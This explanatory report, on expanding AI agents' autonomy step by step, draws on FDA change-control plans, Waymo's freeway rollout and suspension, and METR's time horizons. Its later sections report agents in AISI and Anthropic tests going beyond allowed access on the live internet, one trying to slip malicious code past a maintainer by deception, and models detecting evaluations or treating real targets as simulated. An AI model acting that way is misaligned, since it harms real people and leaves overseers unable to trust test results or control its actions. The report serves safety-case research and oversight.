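The FDA approves a maker's plan for changing its medical software and can punish the maker for departing from it. An AI company that approves its own plan can lower a pass mark just before a test. It could reduce this risk by giving a dated copy of the plan to an outside reviewer who must agree to any amendment, though the reviewer would lack the FDA's legal powers.

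### Narrow plans that expire

The best way to address these problems is to keep plans narrow and let them expire. A narrow plan would cover a few steps within a use that assessors have already examined, such as raising a spending limit or adding more records of a familiar kind. Adding a new kind of tool, or removing human approval for the first time, would need its own assessment.

An expiry date limits how long a company can rely on tests it wrote before it knew how the agent would behave. The FDA's guidance doesn't call for one, but a plan for an agent could lapse after six months, or sooner if the model changes or anyone notices behavior the plan didn't anticipate. In the patient-alarm example, the maker needs a new submission when it wants to advertise the new ability. An AI developer may not want to advertise an ability it discovers, so the discovery alone should end the plan.

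A narrow plan can give a company more time to assess a new tool properly, because the small changes it covers are likely to be the most frequent. The savings may be limited, though, because these changes needed the least scrutiny anyway. This may partly explain the low uptake in medicine, although Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was holding makers back.

Expiry doesn't protect against damage while the plan is in force, so the plan should list only steps whose failures the company can recover from. A store can absorb a few wrong $50 refunds, but it may never recover if an agent deletes its customer records.

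## Widening where driverless cars may operate

A plan approved in advance suits small changes within a use that assessors have already examined. For larger steps, the closest working example is the driverless car. Developers add cities, road types and weather conditions one step at a time, and eventually remove the human driver. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has published papers on how it approves such steps. It had to reverse one in November 2026, after California barred its driverless cars from freeways.

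### How developers define a step

A car's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its developer designed it to drive. California's definition, which Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) quotes, lists geographic area, roadway type, speed range and environmental conditions, including weather and time of day. A developer widens the ODD by changing one of these entries, for instance by adding a city, freeways, night driving or snow.

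Each new place or condition brings its own hazards. A new city has unfamiliar junctions and local traffic rules, darkness makes pedestrians harder to see, and snow hides lane markings. On a freeway, the main difference is speed. With the same braking force, a car needs nearly seven times the distance to stop from 65 mph as from 25 mph. Stopping when the system can't interpret a situation is also less safe there, because the traffic behind is moving fast.

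Removing the safety driver reduces human oversight while the roads and weather stay the same, so it corresponds to reducing human review of an AI agent. Adding freeways is more like widening the agent's permissions. A developer who removed the driver and added freeways at the same time would lose the person best placed to catch mistakes on the new roads.

The ODD on a permit can be much wider than the conditions in which a company actually runs its cars. Waymo's approved ODD in California covers all road types, speed limits and times of day, and all rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved this ODD, including freeways, by March 2025. Waymo decided when to start using that permission, and did not open freeway rides to the public until that November. A company does something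 similar when it gives an AI agent's account broad rights and relies on a settings file to restrict what the agent does. The company can then switch on a right the account already has without anyone reviewing the change, even though this is the step that actually increases the agent's autonomy.

### One expansion in order

Waymo's papers and announcements show roughly how it reached public freeway rides:

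1. **New hazards.** Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release. The first calls for an analysis of what could go wrong, including malfunctions, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse.
2. **Simulation and test tracks.** Waymo puts the software through conflicts that other road users start, such as a car cutting in. It compares the results with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and watching the road.
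3. **A specialist aboard.** Waymo had already driven trucks and cars for millions of miles on freeways with a trained person present. It then spent about a year increasing freeway tests of its passenger cars, according to a company statement that BGR quotes.
4. **Rides for employees.** In January 2024, Waymo (2024) announced freeway trips in Phoenix for its own staff, with nobody at the wheel.
5. **Rides for the public.** Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) opened the service to a growing number of riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

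The last two stages were 22 months apart. Waymo follows a similar order within a new city. In Dallas, it carried nearly 150,000 riders from a waiting list before it opened booking to everyone, and it planned to begin driverless freeway tests there only after that (Waymo, 2026).

Each stage provides evidence that the previous one can't. Simulation covers crashes too dangerous to reproduce on the road, but only those that somebody thought to simulate. Test drives with a specialist in the car can run into situations nobody imagined, but the specialist may take over before it becomes clear what the car would have done. Employees' rides show how the car copes without a specialist to take over, while the company still controls who is inside. People in other cars and road workers don't get to choose whether to take part at any stage.

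### What Waymo reuses and what it tests again

Waymo argues that its approval process is sound, so any release that passes will be acceptably safe, whereas most safety cases are about the safety of a particular system. Favarò and colleagues explain that the argument is meant to hold for later software releases as well as the first. Each release needs new results but not a new argument, much as Salay and colleagues' template lets engineers replace a detector's test scores and keep the claims. The weakness is that a hazard that none of the twelve methods detects can be present in every release.

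The results come from two kinds of data. Some are from tests of the exact configuration that Waymo wants to approve. Others are from earlier approved versions on the road, provided the data "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope". Applied to freeways, the criteria would divide the evidence roughly as follows:

| Criterion | Likely to carry over from city streets | New for freeways |
|---|---|---|
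| System safety | How often sensors and computers fail | What a failure leads to at 65 mph |
| Cybersecurity | Most of the analysis | Effects of an attack at high speed |
| Collision avoidance | The comparison with an attentive driver | Merging, debris and sudden traffic jams |
| Predicted collision rate | The method of calculation | Freeway data for the cars and for human drivers |
| Impeded progress | The reasons why cars stop or get stranded | Stricter limits on stopping in a lane |
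| Rules of the road | Tests of rules common to all roads | Ramps, long lane closures, police slowing traffic |
| Field safety | The monitoring team and its tools | Recovering a stranded car from a freeway |

The hard part is judging which earlier evidence is still relevant. A car that has steered around traffic cones on thousands of city streets has shown that it can recognize cones, but not that it will understand a line of cones closing a freeway lane over several hundred meters when it approaches them at speed at night.

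Favarò and colleagues also describe reviews outside the twelve criteria. Waymo separately checks whether its operations and incident teams can support a new capability, such as freeway driving. A new sensor suite or vehicle model may also get an extra review. These reviews matter for AI agents too, because a company can test a model thoroughly and still have nobody on call when it does something unexpected.

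Waymo's Safety Board can attach limits when it approves a release. It can exclude a condition such as dense fog, introduce the software to part of the fleet first, or cap the total mileage and divide it among cities. The division matters because a condition within the ODD everywhere, such as rain of a given intensity, may be more common in some cities than in others.

A mileage cap limits the damage if a prediction is wrong. Suppose Waymo expects one serious crash per 10 million freeway miles but can't rule out one per 2 million. If it caps the first phase at 200,000 miles, the expected number of serious crashes is at most 0.1, even at the higher rate. An AI developer could cap the number of tasks an agent performs with a new permission for the same reason. A cap helps less when a single failure could be catastrophic.

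Everyone who decides on a release works for Waymo. The people responsible for each method report to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to the Safety Board. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, so an outsider can see what Waymo measures but not how good a result has to be. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks.

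### Rules for keeping the argument current

UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, first published in the US in 2020, requires a developer to maintain the safety case for as long as the product is in use. The developer has to revisit the argument when the product or its environment changes, or when experience on the road contradicts it. The standard leaves the design and the choice of tests largely to the developer.

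UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to spot contradictions early. An indicator ties a measurement to a claim in the safety case and sets a threshold at which the claim no longer counts as supported. For the claim that a car stays out of closed lanes, the indicator might be wrong entries per 1,000 closures the car encounters. If the rate exceeds the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. Ordinary performance figures, such as average trip time, are not safety performance indicators because no safety claim depends on them. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a related practice of monitoring cars after launch to see whether they meet the metrics on which their approval was based.

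UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates in countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the EU but not the US. A manufacturer needs an audited system for managing updates. It must determine whether each update affects anything the authorities approved, and whether it adds or alters functions compared with the vehicle as registered. If an update affects an approval, the manufacturer must return to the authority before sending it out. The check for new or altered functions would cover an update that unlocks freeway driving. It would be less likely to cover a change to route planning on a server that opens freeways without changing the car's software.

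The UN's existing rules on automated driving are narrower. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and, after an amendment, up to 130 km/h. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that both this regulation and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles take human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. The EU's rules tie the criteria to the system's own ODD, but Regulation 157 does not. This link matters when a developer expands where its cars operate, because a car that matches human drivers in a city center may not match them on a motorway. UN negotiators scheduled a broader regulation on automated driving systems for adoption in June 2026. Its main requirements include a safety case and monitoring in use.

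In California, a company needs approval from two agencies before it can charge for driverless rides in a new area. The DMV approves the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the cars may drive. The Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, requires an updated passenger safety plan if the change would materially affect the existing one. In November 2025 the DMV approved Waymo's expansion to areas including San Diego and Sacramento, along with a new vehicle. Waymo filed its updated plan with the Commission the following January, and anyone then had 20 days to respond or protest. Waymo described the new territory as the only change to the ODD. AI developers could copy this format, since it lets a reviewer quickly see which conditions a company wants to change.

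### The freeway suspension

On November 11, 2026, the DMV prohibited Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways", according to a spokesperson quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports another incident, involving highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them.

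The DMV called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's November report on the suspension, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. Both can be true, because a car driving among road workers puts them in danger even if no one is hurt.

The DMV had already restricted Waymo's cars after similar incidents on May 18, and the company had taken corrective steps. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars over a software fault that could make them enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). In July, the head of the federal road safety regulator warned the whole industry about cars that drove into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and cones. So the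 hazard was well known by November, and the corrective steps had not been enough.

A fix is a change to the system, so the safety case needs evidence for it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the UK's defense laboratory, separate two claims about any change: that the agreed change is adequate, and that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly. A recall can reach every car, satisfying the second claim, even if the fix is inadequate. It is easier to show that new software handles the closures that caused the trouble in May than that it handles closures in general. A car that wrongly entered one closure in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of passing a test of 500 closures without a mistake.

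Waymo complied with the order and also paused freeway rides outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The wider pause made sense, because an arrangement of cones that confuses the software in Burlingame could also confuse it in Phoenix. Rides on city streets, which Fortune put at more than half a million a week, continued everywhere.

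### Why a good record did not settle the matter

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77, or 841 fewer crashes in total).

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by an institute that US insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to police than human drivers did. It covered about 50 million miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, though, the cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.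 The two Austin results cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that a good average applies to each new city from the start.

Although Waymo's crash record is strong evidence about the old domain, it provides almost no evidence about a new one that includes freeways or snow. The 82% figure covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures too. The comparison also does not cover snowy conditions, because Waymo's cities get little snow.

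Adding the freeway miles to the total would have shown little about freeway safety. If freeways accounted for 1% of all miles and the cars had ten times as many injury crashes per mile there as on streets, the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.73 per million miles, still 81% below the human rate for streets. A developer needs separate figures for the new domain, even if there is too little data at first to prove anything.

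Crash rates also miss the kind of failure that led to the order. If a car drives through a work zone and hits nobody, the drive just adds crash-free miles to the record. A count of entries into closed lanes would have included every such failure. The equivalent mistake for an AI agent would be to count only data leaks and outages, and ignore the times the agent opened files it had no reason to open.

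Waymo uses its safety framework and safety case to decide, before release, whether its cars are safe enough. Afterward it uses the crash record to check the framework and the safety case, but doesn't claim that the record shows the cars are safe enough. The May and November incidents should likewise count as evidence against whatever in the approval process led Waymo to believe that the cars would respect a freeway closure.

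Stopping freeway rides could itself cause harm, because people who can't take a driverless car may drive themselves, and human drivers crash on freeways too. Waymo cites RAND Corporation modeling in which releasing cars slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. This modeling supports freeway rides only if there is evidence that the cars are better than human drivers on freeways, and Waymo did not yet have enough freeway miles to show that. The risk also fell partly on road workers, who gain little from a passenger's faster trip.

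### Taking back one step

Waymo could withdraw from freeways without shutting down because the boundary was easy to enforce. A map shows which roads are freeways, and the cars can plan routes that avoid them. Waymo's approval process also provides for a partial suspension of service. If every trip had included freeway driving, Waymo would have had to either stop all service or keep driving on freeways.

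Waymo planned to continue freeway tests with trained specialists aboard, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Returning to this earlier stage, rather than starting over, lets Waymo collect the evidence it needs while a person can still intervene. The DMV's order covered both permits that allow driverless operation, one for testing and one for public service, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains. The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

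A company that withdraws an AI agent's permission to change a database could likewise let the agent keep proposing changes for people to approve. That works only if the company still has people who know how to review them. If it moved its reviewers to other jobs when it removed the approval step, it can't go back to that step.

Withdrawing autonomy can also be risky when a task is unfinished. Waymo designs its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over safely, when they meet conditions outside their operating limits. A safe place to stop is harder to find on a freeway than on a side street. An AI agent that loses its permissions halfway through moving customer records could leave them split between two systems. The developer should decide in advance which tasks the agent may finish and how someone can undo the rest.

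Even a clean withdrawal from freeways does not fully restore the old safety case. City streets have construction closures too, so the safety case for street driving also relies on the claim that the car recognizes a closed lane. An engineer tracing the effects of the November incidents would have to mark that claim for rechecking, along with everything in the street argument that depends on it. Waymo may have good reasons to keep driving in cities meanwhile, including lower speeds and a long record of few injuries, but it would have to make a new argument that uses what it learned on the freeway.

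## Evidence that must be produced again when an AI agent gains freedom

After engineers have marked a claim for rechecking, someone has to decide which tests to run again. A test result becomes outdated when the agent is used under conditions the test didn't cover. Few developers have the time and money to rerun every test after each change. METR's standard measurement of one model takes about 1,000 runs and usually at least a week or two, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators struggling with the pace of new models and soaring computing costs. Developers can therefore save work by knowing which results each kind of increase in autonomy invalidates.

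### New tools and tests of inability

A new tool can make a model more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents with tools such as search or code execution are increasingly useful for parts of biological design, according to a summary by techUK, a British trade association.

The developer should rerun the full set of stand-in tasks with the new tool. Rerunning only the tasks where the tool looks useful would require the developer to predict where it helps, which the test should make unnecessary. Suppose a model failed all 60 tasks without the tool but passes three with it. The inability argument no longer holds, because it depends on the model failing every task. The three passes don't prove that the model can do the harm, because the stand-in tasks are easier than causing the real harm. The developer has to find harder tasks that the model still fails, or rely on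 safeguards instead.

Earlier test results still apply when a model gains a new tool if the testers had already given it a more powerful one. A model tested with free use of code execution, for example, gains little from a calculator. Other tools are harder to rank. Searching a company's own documents covers less than searching the whole web, but it can expose passwords stored in those documents.

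The developer should also repeat the behavior tests with realistic output from the tool, including text written by strangers, and check that the monitoring program records what the agent does with the tool.

### Wider permissions and the cost of a mistake

Wider permissions increase the harm an agent's mistake can do, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring says that the potential harm also grows with the stakes of the task.

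Suppose an agent that can only read a customer database makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000, and each mistake costs $50 to fix. The expected cost is five cents a task. With write access, a mistake might overwrite thousands of records and cost $50,000. Even if the agent's error rate stays the same, the expected cost rises to $50 a task. The error rate would have to fall to one serious mistake in a million tasks to bring the expected cost back to five cents. The company would need about three million test tasks without a serious mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

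Limiting the damage and testing the limit is more practical than running three million tests before changing a setting. The company could stop the agent from changing more than 20 records per task. It could also deliberately corrupt a copy of the database and time how long staff take to restore it. A few such drills give better evidence about the new risk than thousands of reruns of the old read-only tasks.

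Behavior tests must be repeated when an agent gains a new permission, because the earlier tests gave it no opportunity to misuse that permission. An agent without write access could not have damaged records even if it was inclined to, so its clean test results partly reflect what it was unable to reach. The new tests have to give the agent the permission, or a convincing imitation of it, and some reason to misuse it, such as a task that it can't finish by the approved route.

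### What happened when AISI left the internet open

In July 2026, AISI ran tests that unintentionally came close to this description. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation of hacking ability, in which seven models made a total of 122 attempts at challenges on two simulated computer networks. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet, mainly so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that block dangerous use, to measure the most the models could do. The versions sold to the public don't run under these conditions.

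AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project and to deceive the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect.

AISI's explanation is partly that the agents were trying to solve a hard challenge and kept looking for a way to do it. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since in some runs the agent went beyond the scope even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also hadn't told the agents to keep away from real people. It had not been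 clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

AISI also blames an outdated decision. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The permission stayed the same, but the evidence for it came from weaker models. Giving the same model more autonomy creates a similar gap in a safety case, because the existing evidence was gathered when the model had narrower access.

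Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 9 of the 10 runs and 17 of the 19 actions. Those 9 runs were 21% of its 43. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the tenth run, out of 35. The other five models had no such runs, but this is weak evidence in their favor because they shared only 44 attempts, fewer than nine each on average. The 21% is not a dependable rate for Mythos 5 either. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, and that agent left material online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The tests also combined open internet access with disabled classifiers, so they can't show how much each contributed.

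To support a claim about monitoring, a developer who widens an agent's access should measure the time from the first bad action to the alert, as well as how fast staff react to the alert. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun on July 25 and the alert came on July 28. A drill that measured only staff reaction time would have given an excellent result despite this delay. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, and the institute is now adding monitoring that can block actions during an evaluation. It also now requires a positive reason for granting internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber tests.

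### Access that nobody meant to grant

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, confirms the nine runs and says the actions affected real people and organizations. The company had been investigating incidents of its own since July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration gave it internet access.

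A safety case built on those evaluations would have listed "no internet access" as context, which would have been false from the start. Tracing changes can't reveal this error because nothing changed. Before each run, testers can check for it by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, then store the result with the evidence.

Finding the incidents afterward took much more work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This suggests that such events were rare, although the Claude model reviewing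 the transcripts might share the blind spots of the Claude models that produced them.

Testing what an agent does with a new freedom requires granting it that freedom or simulating that freedom well, so the test needs safeguards of its own. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

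### Longer tasks and METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people, and has the agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

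METR updated the measure on November 20, 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

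METR's earlier estimates show how wide the uncertainty can be. In March, METR (2026) noted that it had only about 230 tasks, covering lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none over 30 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the set were 16 hours or longer. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured.

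In a safety case, the time horizon is most useful for arguing that a model is unable to do something harmful. If a harmful project would take an expert a year, a horizon of a week is evidence that the model couldn't complete it alone. The horizon is much less useful for showing that an agent can safely be left to work longer. It refers to how long a person would need to do a task, and METR warns that it is not how long an agent can act autonomously. It also doesn't show whether an agent fails harmlessly or by deleting something.

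A 50% success rate is also very low for a safety argument. METR publishes an 80% time horizon but not a 99% one. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks would affect the result more. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of human working time, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of only about 35 minutes.

Whether an agent fails depends heavily on which task it gets. METR found that among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer with time for 100 test runs will therefore learn more from 100 different long tasks than from ten tasks repeated ten times.

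Extrapolating from short tasks is also risky. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An agent that handled one tenfold increase in task length well may not handle the next.

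METR's original tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Agents did worse on messier tasks. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So a developer who lets an agent work for a day instead of an hour needs day-long tests on the kind of work the agent will do.

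Those tests should record when each error happened as well as how many there were. If the agent makes one error in its first hour and six in its eighth, an hourly average hides the increase. An hour-long test also leaves little time for the agent to notice an early mistake or build on it. In a longer test, testers can plant a small mistake near the start, such as a wrong figure in a file the agent will use later, and see which it does.

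### Less review and the data that goes with it

When reviewers reject an agent's work, they also produce a record of the mistake, its type, and what the agent was doing at the time. Once the reviews stop, the company learns of mistakes only when they cause trouble, which may be weeks later or never.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes a week, and reviewers check them all and reject 20. If the company's work shifts in a way that doubles the agent's error rate, rejections rise to about 40 and someone will probably notice within a week. If the company reviews only a random 5% of the changes, it expects one rejection a week before the error rate doubles and two afterward. Telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence takes about three months, during which the agent makes about 500 mistakes. Reviewing a sample is far better than reviewing nothing, but the company should choose the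 sample size based on how quickly it needs to notice a change in the error rate.

The old review records are the best available evidence on whether to drop the reviews, and engineers should use them before the reviews stop. They can apply every change that reviewers rejected over the past six months to a copy of the system and see what it would have done. They should add an allowance for mistakes the reviewers missed, based on how many planted faults the reviewers failed to catch. If most of the rejected changes would have been harmless, the case for dropping the reviews is fairly good. If two of them would have taken the service down, the company knows roughly how many outages to expect.

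Records of harm stop being useful evidence as soon as the review ends. The July incident caused no known harm largely because people were careful, and AISI says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. The number of attempts remains useful afterward, just as entries into closed lanes are a better guide than crashes to how Waymo's cars handle work zones.

### When a model recognizes the test

New tests are useful only if the agent behaves in them as it would in real use. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering the question is different from answering yes, and a model that answers yes may still behave normally. In a pessimistic case, a model would misbehave in 1% of tasks when it didn't suspect a test and never when it did. If it suspected a test in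 96% of runs, only 40 of 1,000 test runs could reveal the misbehavior, and the chance that none of them would is about 67%.

The more dangerous a new permission is, the less willing a developer will be to test it on real systems, and the model may find it easier to recognize an imitation as a test. Both AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. A safety case could rely on the improvement only if training explains it.

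A model can also mistake real life for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behavior, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to think that nothing was real.

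A developer should give bad test results more weight than good ones. An agent that abuses a new permission in a test has failed, whether or not it believed the test was real. If it behaves well, the developer still has to show that the test was convincing to the agent, for instance by building it from the company's own past work. Reading the model's written reasoning can help, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

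The table lists the main evidence to replace after each kind of increase in autonomy. It applies when the model is unchanged and its earlier tests covered only the old conditions.

| Increment | Stale evidence | New test |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Tasks the model failed without the tool; behavior tests without the tool's output | All the stand-in tasks again, with the tool; behavior tests with realistic output |
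| Wider permission | Estimates of the damage from one mistake; good behavior where the agent had no chance to do harm | Drills in limiting and repairing damage; tests with the permission and a reason to misuse it; time from first bad action to alert |
| Longer task | Error rates from short tasks | Many different tasks of the full new length, recording when errors occur; early planted mistakes |
| Less human review | Records of harm while reviewers were catching mistakes | Past rejected changes applied to a copy of the system; continued review of a random sample |

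## How much past safe operation says about the next step

When an agent has worked for months without a serious failure, its developer will want to count that record as a reason to give it more autonomy. Statisticians can calculate how much confidence a clean record supports, but the calculation rests on assumptions that often stop holding when the agent is given more autonomy.

### From zero failures to a failure rate

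Suppose an agent has finished *n* tasks without a serious failure. If each task independently has the same probability *p* of a serious failure, the probability of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability falls as *p* rises, and statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p* at the value where it reaches 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to *e*^(−*pn*), which equals 5% when *pn* is 2.996. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

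After 10,000 one-hour tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 3 divided by 10,000, or 0.03% per task. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. For 99% confidence, a developer would use 4.6 instead of 3.

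Drug companies use the rule when a suspected side effect does not appear in a trial. For very rare failures, the rule requires a great deal of evidence. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a driverless car would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as those drivers.

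Testers of language models have the same difficulty. Two thousand runs typically produce no failure, but *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that "zero is not a rate". By the rule of three, that result only puts an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate. The ALE method makes a failure more common by reversing the effect of fine-tuning on the model's output, measures the increased rate, and uses it to estimate the ordinary rate. This can provide an estimate instead of an upper limit, but only for a failure the testers have already specified.

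### When the next task is longer

If an agent's risk is the same in every hour, a ten-hour task is like ten one-hour tasks in a row, and the 10,000 clean one-hour tasks limit its chance of failure to about 0.3%. But none of those tests ran past the first hour, so they give no evidence about whether the risk rises after that. If the risk in the second hour is twice that in the first, the risk in the third three times, and so on, the limit is 1.6%. If the risk doubles every hour, the limit is 28%.

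Researchers disagree about which case is closest to the truth. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that a constant risk per minute of human working time roughly explained METR's results. He gave up that view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the data and found that risk fell as a task went on for every model.

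*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves are inconclusive, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 20% risk of failure each hour and the other half have a 1% risk. The average risk in the first hour is 10.5%. By the sixth hour, most of the high-risk tasks have failed, so the average risk among the tasks still running is about 6%, although no task has become safer.

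Comparing two runs of a short task with one run of a longer task can help to separate the two explanations. If risk is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a similar two-hour task once, but if risk rises during a task, it is less likely to complete the two-hour one. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found signs of rising risk in all five frontier models in an older release. In a newer release, the result depended on the source of the estimates of how long each task takes a person. When Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people, the effect was not statistically clear for any of the ten frontier models. The method also assumes that the first hour of a long task resembles a one-hour task, which can't be confirmed from METR's data. It also measures task failure, which is often harmless.

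Risk would rise if mistakes led to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found that models perform worse when they can still see their own earlier errors, and that hiding older turns helped. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured average accuracy per step at 58% in the first third of long tasks and 44% in the last third, but found that hiding older turns made performance worse. The tasks may explain the difference, since hiding old turns can only help if the agent doesn't need what was in them. Mittal tested small or older models on artificial tasks, so the percentages don't predict how a current agent would perform.

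A developer can avoid the dispute by running 1,000 ten-hour tasks. If all of them are clean, the rule of three gives the same 0.3% limit without any assumption about how risk changes from hour to hour. The tests take 10,000 hours of agent time, as much as the one-hour tests did.

### Adding what the developer already knew

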